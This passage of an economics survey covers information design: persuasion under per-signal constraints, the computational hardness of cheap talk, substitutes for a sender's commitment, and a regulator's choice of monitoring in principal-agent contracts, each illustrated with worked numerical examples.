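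The sender can lose nearly all of her payoff when a constraint applies to every signal instead of on average. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the sender earns 2q − 1 if the receiver's posterior q for state 1 is above 1/2, and nothing otherwise. A rule caps q at 1/2 + ε. If the cap applies to the average, it has no effect, because posteriors always average to the prior of 1/2. She reveals the state and earns 1/2. If the cap applies to every signal, her best option is to produce posteriors of 0 and 1/2 + ε, the latter with probability 1/(1 + 2ε). She earns 2ε at the higher posterior and nothing at the lower one, so her average payoff is 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is about 0.02 when ε is 0.01. The loss is limited if splitting a belief never multiplies her payoff by more than some factor M. Applying m convex constraints to every signal instead of on average then reduces her payoff by a factor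 of at most M^m. For a second-price auction of a single item, M is 2, so applying a single constraint to every signal at most halves her payoff.

Restrictions on the receiver's actions can force the sender to disclose more. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) studies receivers with quotas. Suppose the judge may convict at most 40% of defendants, and the prosecutor would rather convict the guilty if she must choose. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judge then convicts all 300 who are guilty and only 100 who are innocent, so he is right in 900 cases, compared with 700 without the quota. With two states and two actions, a tighter quota never hurts the receiver, as long as it would still let him act correctly if he knew the state. With three states, a tighter quota can hurt him even if it meets this condition.

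### Talk without commitment

In cheap talk, the sender sees the state and then says whatever suits her. In equilibrium, the receiver responds optimally to what her messages mean, and in every state she sends only messages that are best for her given his responses. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which her messages mean nothing and he ignores them. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* studies how hard it is to find the sender's best equilibrium.

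In an example from Babichenko and colleagues, states 0 and 1 are equally likely and the receiver has four actions.

| Action | Sender, state 0 | Sender, state 1 | Receiver, state 0 | Receiver, state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −5 | 3 |

As the receiver's posterior for state 1 rises, his best action changes from 1 to 2 at 1/4, from 2 to 3 at 1/2, and from 3 to 4 at 3/4. A sender with commitment sends a "low" signal with probability 3/4 in state 0 and 1/4 in state 1, and a "high" signal otherwise. The receiver's posterior is 1/4 after the low signal, where he takes action 2, and 3/4 after the high signal, where he takes action 3. The sender earns 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1.

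Without commitment, the sender would not follow this scheme. In state 0 she would always send "low", which gives her 2 instead of −2, and in state 1 she would always send "high". The signals would then reveal the state, and the receiver would switch to actions 1 and 4. But the sender would then prefer to send the wrong signal, which would give her 3 instead of −1.

At a posterior of 1/4, the receiver is indifferent between actions 1 and 2, and at 3/4 he is indifferent between actions 3 and 4. If he picks each action in the pair with probability 1/2, either signal gives the sender an expected payoff of 1/2 in either state, so she is willing to mix the signals in the proportions that produce these posteriors. This is her best equilibrium, giving her half of what she would get with commitment, compared with 0 from babbling.

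Her loss does not benefit the receiver, who expects a payoff of 1 with or without her commitment. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that such waste is typical, since for almost all payoffs a cheap talk outcome is efficient only if neither side randomizes. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) cites a related result by Lipnowski and Ravid that, for almost every prior, a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state either gets her ideal payoff from cheap talk or would gain from commitment.

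### Why the best equilibrium is hard to find

With commitment, the sender can treat her signals as recommendations. She chooses the probability of recommending each action in each state. Her payoff and the conditions under which the receiver obeys are linear in these probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large.

Cheap talk adds two restrictions. In each state, the sender may send only signals that are best for her in that state, and she cannot deviate to a posterior that none of her equilibrium signals produces. Babichenko and colleagues note that a linear program could handle either restriction alone. They prove that with both, it is NP-hard even to approximate her best equilibrium payoff. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium is better for her, or for the receiver, than babbling.

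The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The game has a state for each clause, and states for "x is true" and "x is false" in each clause that mentions x. The sender earns 1 in the "x is true" states if she pools them all under one signal. She loses 7 in a clause's own state unless she pools it with three variable states that satisfy the clause. With commitment, she could split a state between these two purposes, but in cheap talk she sends whichever signal gives her the higher payoff in each state. Her best payoff therefore determines how many variables one can set without contradicting a clause, a number that is NP-hard to compute.

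The theorem rules out only very precise approximation. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it shows that getting within 1/113,792 of the best payoff is hard, so a fast method that always came within 0.01 would not contradict it. Babichenko and colleagues did not try to improve the 1/113,792 figure.

They also find two easy cases. If the number of states is fixed, the sender needs no more signals than there are states, and a computer can search all possible equilibria in time polynomial in the number of actions. The search time grows very quickly with the number of states, so this is practical only when there are few states. If the receiver has two actions, the sender only has to check whether he would obey if she recommended the action she prefers in each state. If he would not, she can do no better than babbling.

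For example, a car is equally likely to have a serious fault, a slight fault or none, and the mechanic wants to repair it if there is any fault. The owner gains 3 from repairing a serious fault and loses 1 from any other repair. He follows the mechanic's advice, because a recommended repair gains him 1 on average. If he lost 4 from repairing a slight fault, he would ignore her advice. Whether the problem stays easy with three actions is an open question.

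Babichenko and colleagues connect their work to language-model agents that play games such as Diplomacy, where players negotiate without commitment before they move.

### Substitutes for commitment

A sender who cannot commit may still have evidence she cannot forge. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, consider a sender who runs tests in private and shows only the results she likes. The receiver does not know how many tests she could run. They prove that she can still get her full commitment payoff in equilibrium if two conditions hold. She must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a "punishing" response that the sender does not prefer in any state to the actions he takes under the commitment scheme. The second condition always holds when the sender's preferences are the same in every state.

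In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it if he is at least 75% sure that it is good. With commitment, the seller would use one test that all good products and a third of bad ones pass, and she would sell two times in three. Now suppose she can always run one test, and after each test there is a 50% chance that she can run another. She uses a stricter test, which only a fifth of bad products pass, repeats it as often as she can, and shows the buyer one pass if she gets any. Over all her attempts, a bad product has a 1/3 chance of passing at least once, the same as under commitment. The buyer discounts the pass because he knows that she may be hiding failures. If she shows him nothing, or any other test, he does not buy.

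Arieli and Stewart also show that, in this example, the seller cannot get the commitment payoff if there is even a small chance that she cannot run any test. The buyer must reject the product when the seller is silent, or sellers with bad results would stay silent. But the buyer then sometimes rejects a good product that the seller could not test, which never happens under the commitment scheme. The result can also fail if the receiver has no response that punishes the sender, because a sender who learns the state may then gain by withholding it.

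Promises of payment can also replace commitment. In Geffner (2026), *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, the sender cannot commit to a disclosure policy but can sign contracts that depend on the receiver's action and on the state, which someone verifies afterwards. In the earlier example, the buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 from a bad one, and thinks it good with probability 0.3. The seller publicly commits to a lottery over two contracts. With probability 4/7 she must destroy a large sum of money if he buys a bad product, and with probability 3/7 she owes nothing. Only she sees which contract she has drawn.

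The seller recommends only good products under the penalty contract and every product otherwise. The buyer therefore hears "buy" for every good product and for 3/7 of bad ones. This is the prosecutor's original scheme, so the buyer follows the advice, and she sells 60% of the time without ever destroying any money.

Geffner proves that such lotteries give the sender exactly her commitment payoff for any finite number of states and actions, and that the best lottery can be found in polynomial time. Secrecy is essential, because a buyer who knew that no penalty applied would ignore the recommendation. If the sender must use a single fixed contract but may also promise the receiver money, finding the best contract is NP-hard even when the receiver has only two actions.

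## Choosing what an employer sees of a worker's effort

*Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, which Babichenko and colleagues published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2026, studies an employer who cannot see how hard her worker tries. She therefore ties his pay to something she can see, such as an inspector's report. The information goes to the person who pays, whereas in persuasion it goes to the person who acts. The paper works out which outcomes are possible when a regulator chooses how much the report reveals.

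### Hidden effort and contracts

The worker (the agent) chooses an action that the employer (the principal) cannot see. Economists call this hidden action or moral hazard. Action a brings the employer an expected income of r_a and costs the worker c_a. The difference, w_a = r_a − c_a, is the action's welfare, and the worker's pay determines how the two split it. The worker can also do nothing, which costs him nothing and earns the employer nothing. Action 1 is the cheapest of the other actions.

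In the textbook model, the employer sees an outcome, such as the month's sales, which both brings in her income and gives her evidence about his effort. Babichenko and colleagues separate these two roles. Her income depends on the action, but she can base his pay only on a signal. In a long project, for instance, the quality of the work may become clear only at the end, while some evidence about it arrives at once. The information structure fixes how likely each signal is under each action. Events run in this order:

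1. The regulator chooses the information structure.
2. The employer offers a contract, which sets a payment for each signal.
3. The worker takes the action with the highest expected pay minus cost. If two actions tie, he takes the one the employer prefers.
4. The signal appears and the employer pays.

The main results assume limited liability: no payment can be negative, so the employer can withhold a bonus but cannot fine the worker. The regulator has no say over the contract, and the employer always picks the one that is best for her.

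### What the regulator can bring about

If the worker takes action a for an expected payment of s, the employer gets r_a − s and he gets s − c_a. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some action and some payment produce it. For a risk-neutral worker, who cares only about his expected pay, Babichenko and colleagues prove that a feasible pair is implementable exactly when

employer's payoff ≥ max(0, w₁)

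worker's payoff ≥ 0

The regulator cannot push either party below these limits, because the worker can always do nothing and the employer can in effect do the same by offering no pay. The employer can also ignore the signal and pay a flat c₁, which is just enough for the worker to take action 1 and leaves her with w₁.

More surprisingly, nothing else limits the regulator. Any action whose welfare is at least max(0, w₁) is implementable, at any expected pay from c_a up to r_a − max(0, w₁). Two signals, "high" and "low", are enough. To implement action a at expected pay s, the regulator sets

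p = 1 − (c_a − c₁)/s

The report is always high if the worker takes action a or one that requires more effort. If he takes an action that requires less effort, the report is high with probability p.

The employer's best way to get the worker to take action a is then to pay s for a high report and nothing for a low one. If he switched to action 1, he would save c_a − c₁ in effort but lose the payment with probability 1 − p. By the choice of p, the expected loss (1 − p)s equals the saving, so he is just willing to take action a. He would switch if she paid any less for a high report. Paying anything for a low report would make switching more attractive, so she would have to raise the high payment too.

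Apart from a, the employer can get the worker to take only action 1. Actions that take more effort than a produce the same report as a, so the worker would do extra work for the same pay. Actions that take less effort than a produce the same reports as action 1 and require at least as much effort as action 1.

### An example with two actions

Suppose action 1 brings in 2 and costs the worker 1, while action 2 brings in 10 and costs him 4. Welfare is then 1 under action 1 and 6 under action 2. The employer can always get 1 from action 1, so she will pay at most 9 for action 2, and the worker will not take it for less than 4. The regulator can implement any expected pay between 4 and 9.

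| Chance that action 1 gets a high report (p) | Action the employer buys | Expected pay | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3/5 | 2 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At p = 1/2, a worker who slacks still gets a high report half the time. The difference in cost is 3, so the employer has to offer 6 to make slacking unattractive. Noisier monitoring raises the worker's gain until p passes 2/3. Then action 2 would cost the employer more than 9, so she settles for action 1 and pays 1, and the worker's gain drops from 5 to 0.

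At exactly p = 2/3, the employer gets 1 from either action, so the worker gains 5 only if the employer breaks the tie in favor of action 2. A regulator who wanted to favor the worker would do better to choose p slightly below 2/3. At p = 0.65, the worker's gain is about 4.6 and the employer strictly prefers action 2. The regulator also has to know the costs and incomes, because a small error near 2/3 can leave the worker with nothing.

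The regulator can even keep the employer from getting the worker to take the best action. Suppose there is also an action 3, which brings in 16 and costs 6, so its welfare is 10. Under the scheme for action 2, the report is high after either action, so no contract can reward the worker for the extra effort. The employer gets at most 6, although the employer and worker could have shared 10.

This power depends on how far the regulator may blur the report. In the conference version, Babichenko and colleagues also consider reports that name an action and may be off by at most d places in the list of actions. The regulator can implement an action only if every run of 2d + 1 consecutive actions includes one whose welfare is no higher than that action's. With d = 1, an action is ruled out if three neighboring actions all create more welfare. With d = 0, the employer sees the action itself and pays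 for one with the highest welfare. In the unrestricted model, finding the right p takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether an action is implementable is NP-complete if the rules cap the probability that a given action leads to a given signal.

### Fines and risk

Babichenko and colleagues show that if the employer can fine the worker, the same actions are implementable but the worker's gain is always 0. If a contract left him with more, the employer could subtract a small amount from every payment without changing his choice. At p = 1/2 in the example, she would pay him 4 for a high report and fine him 2 for a low one. The difference is still 6, so he takes action 2, but he only covers his cost and she keeps the entire welfare of 6. A risk-neutral worker therefore gains from noise only when the employer cannot fine him.

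A risk-averse worker values a payment z at v(z), where each extra unit of money adds less value than the one before. The theorem has the same form, except that the employer's fallback is r₁ − v⁻¹(c₁), where v⁻¹(c₁) is the certain payment that exactly compensates him for action 1. If that fallback is negative, her limit is again 0.

The regulator can now also destroy value while keeping the action fixed. Suppose the worker values a payment z at v(z) = √z, and the two actions reduce his utility by 1 and 2, so that he would again take them for certain payments of 1 and 4. The employer's incomes are still 2 and 10. Let the report be high half the time after action 2 and a quarter of the time after action 1. To get action 2, the employer has to offer a bonus of 16 for a high report. The worker then expects 1/2 × 4 − 2 = 0 from action 2 and 1/4 × 4 − 1 = 0 from action 1. The employer pays 8 on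 average and keeps 2. If she could see his effort, she would pay 4 and keep 6. The worker is no better off, because the extra 4 only compensates him for uncertain pay.

With an expected pay of 8, the regulator can give this worker any gain from 0 up to √8 − 2, or about 0.83. For a risk-neutral worker, the action and the expected pay would determine his gain. Fines again bring a risk-averse worker's gain to 0, but the employer can still get anything from 1 to 6.

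### What information replaces here

The employer has to use payment as well as information. She always pays the risk-neutral worker at least the cost of his effort on average. The prosecutor can get convictions without paying the judge because the judge wants to convict when guilt is likely enough. The worker, however, gains nothing from effort except his pay, and he already knows what effort costs him, so nothing in the inspector's report could make him work for free. The information structure determines which action the employer pays for and who keeps the surplus.

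If information replaces a payment here, it replaces one from the regulator, who could raise the worker's gain from 0 to 2 by paying him a subsidy of 2. With a noisier report, the money comes from the employer instead.

The report works through what the employer would see if the worker slacked, not by changing her beliefs, since there is no prior over actions. In the two-signal scheme for a risk-neutral worker, he takes the intended action and the report is always high, so she learns nothing from reading it. The usual method of splitting a prior into posteriors therefore does not carry over. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) instead uses likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a signal is under different levels of effort.

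In other settings, contracts can help identify the best disclosure. In *Information Design in Smooth Games*, Smolin and Yamashita (2026) study games in which players choose from a continuum of actions and their payoffs change smoothly. They show that an information structure is optimal if a principal could also implement the resulting equilibrium with a contract.

### The same pattern in monopoly pricing

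Babichenko and colleagues compare their theorem to a result in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013). In that paper, a monopolist learns something about her customers, divides them into segments and sets a price for each. Depending on what she learns, any combination of profit and consumer surplus can result, provided that consumers do not lose, she earns at least what she would with a single price, and their sum does not exceed the value of all worthwhile trades.

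Suppose 60 customers value a product at 2 and 40 value it at 1, and it costs nothing to make. With a single price, the seller charges 2 and earns 120, and consumers gain nothing. If she knows each customer's valuation, she earns 160. Suppose instead that the 40 low-value customers are in a segment with 40 of the high-value ones. She earns 80 from that segment whether she charges 1 or 2. If she charges 1 there and 2 to the remaining 20 customers, she still earns 120 in total, but the high-value customers in the mixed segment gain a total of 40.

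The best outcome for consumers again depends on a tie, since the seller would earn just as much by charging 2 in both segments. With 39 high-value customers in the mixed segment instead of 40, she would strictly prefer a price of 1 there, and consumers would gain 39. In both models, the party who sets the terms is guaranteed only what she could earn without any information, and the designer can give the rest to the other side.

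Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company could release its user data in this way to benefit consumers. One difficulty is that the company would have to assign customers with the same valuation to different segments at random, so they would have reason to hide how much they were willing to pay.

*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) corrects the published article's proposition that one segment per price is always enough to produce every outcome. Segments with identical customers but different prices are a counterexample. The main theorem stands, and one segment per price is still enough unless the seller would earn the same from the whole market by setting the price at any customer's valuation.

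### Who gains from better monitoring

Earlier research mostly took the employer's perspective and ranked monitoring systems by how much she must pay to induce effort. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, traces this work to Bengt Holmström, who showed in 1979 that adding a signal lowers the employer's cost if it carries new information about the worker's action. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1983 that adding noise to a system never lowers that cost. In many pairs of systems, neither is a noisier version of the other, so later authors looked for rankings that cover more cases.

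Xia's own ranking, for limited liability and risk-neutral workers, compares the patterns of expected pay that each system allows. One system costs the employer no more than another for every target action and cost function exactly when non-negative payments based on it can reproduce every pattern the other allows. In the two-action example, the contract at p = 1/2 gives the worker expected pay of 6 for action 2 and 3 for action 1. An employer with the more accurate report, p = 1/4, could reproduce this by paying 6 for a high report and 2 for a low one. She can also offer expected pay of 4 for action 2 and 1 for action 1, which would require a fine of 2 at p = 1/2. The more accurate system is therefore cheaper under limited liability, but if fines are allowed, an employer of a risk-neutral worker does equally well with either system.

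The worker, by contrast, can gain from a less accurate indicator. Mahzoon and colleagues let him choose the indicator that determines his pay, as executives and professional athletes often do in negotiations. Suppose a project is worth 10 if it succeeds. It always succeeds if the worker makes an effort and succeeds half the time if he doesn't. Effort costs him 1. If the employer can base pay on success, she offers a bonus of 2 and keeps 8, and the worker gains 1. He would rather have an indicator that also reports success in 60% of failures. Without effort, he would then get a good report 80% of the time, so the employer has to offer a bonus of 5. He gains 4 and she keeps 5, which is what she would get if he made no effort.

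This indicator is a noisy version of the project's outcome, whereas the regulator in the earlier model can base signals directly on the action. If outcomes are weak evidence of effort, adding noise to them may not give the worker the whole surplus above the employer's fallback payoff. Mahzoon and colleagues give a sufficient condition for him to capture it, and show that two signals are always enough for his best indicator. In *Optimal technology design* (Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2023), the worker designs the production technology itself, and at least one optimal design again uses only distributions over two outputs.

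A regulator may want a fair division instead of the best outcome for one side. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Principal-Agent Problem with Third Party*, use Babichenko and colleagues' theorem to find the implementable payoffs that best serve a chosen social goal, then construct the signals. In the two-action example, maximizing the payoff of whoever is worse off gives each party 3. That requires an expected pay of 7, so p is 4/7. If action 1 brought in 5 instead of 2, the employer's fallback would be 4, and the regulator could give the worker at most 2 of the total 6.

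### Combining persuasion with pay

An employer may also know something that the worker does not, such as how difficult a task is. She can then choose both what to tell him and how to pay him. In *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality*, the sender can see whether the receiver follows her recommendation. Castiglioni and Chen (2024), in *Hiring for An Uncertain Task*, study the case where the employer sees only the result of the work. In one of their examples, the owner of a lost item has to decide both how to describe it in a notice and what reward to offer.

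The difficulty of finding the best combination depends on how openly the employer states the pay. If payments may depend on facts the worker does not know, as in a notice that promises "a generous reward", an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best combination in polynomial time. If the worker must know the contract before he acts, even approximating it beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard. An efficient approximation is possible again if his pay must be a fixed share of the income he brings in.

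Sometimes a sender has to pay someone else to produce her evidence. Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, consider intermediaries such as credit rating agencies and AI auditors, who privately decide how thoroughly to investigate. The sender can base the fee only on what the receiver finally does, so she cannot get some investigations done however much she pays. If the intermediary's own benefit from the receiver's choices differs from hers only by a constant, a flat fee is enough. In *Information Design with Agency*, payment depends on the message, and the intermediary can secretly use a default procedure instead of the one the sender designed. The sender then has to choose between messages that persuade the audience and messages that reveal whether the intermediary did as she asked.

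*Contracting and Disclosure of Managerial Actions* (Kawamura, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the worker receives a signal about what the employer has done. Its example is the media company Warner Bros. Discovery, which set up a $38.7 million bonus pool in 2025 before its board had decided whether to sell or split the company. In the model, the manager chooses between two plans. The worker's effort raises output more under plan A, but plan B gives the manager a private benefit that also grows with that effort.

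Suppose a success is worth 100 and effort costs the worker 30. Effort raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points under A and by 20 under B. A worker who knows the plan is A needs a bonus of 50 to make an effort, and one who knows it is B needs 150, which is more than a success is worth. If he sees a signal that leaves A twice as likely as B, a bonus of about 64 is enough.

The manager's best policy always sends the encouraging signal after A and may sometimes send it after B. This resembles the prosecutor's scheme, but unlike the prosecutor, the manager chooses the state. The more often B produces the encouraging signal, the more attractive B becomes to her. She then chooses B more often, which makes the signal less convincing and raises the bonus she must offer. If she could commit in advance to when she would choose each plan, full disclosure would be at least as good for her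 as any other policy.
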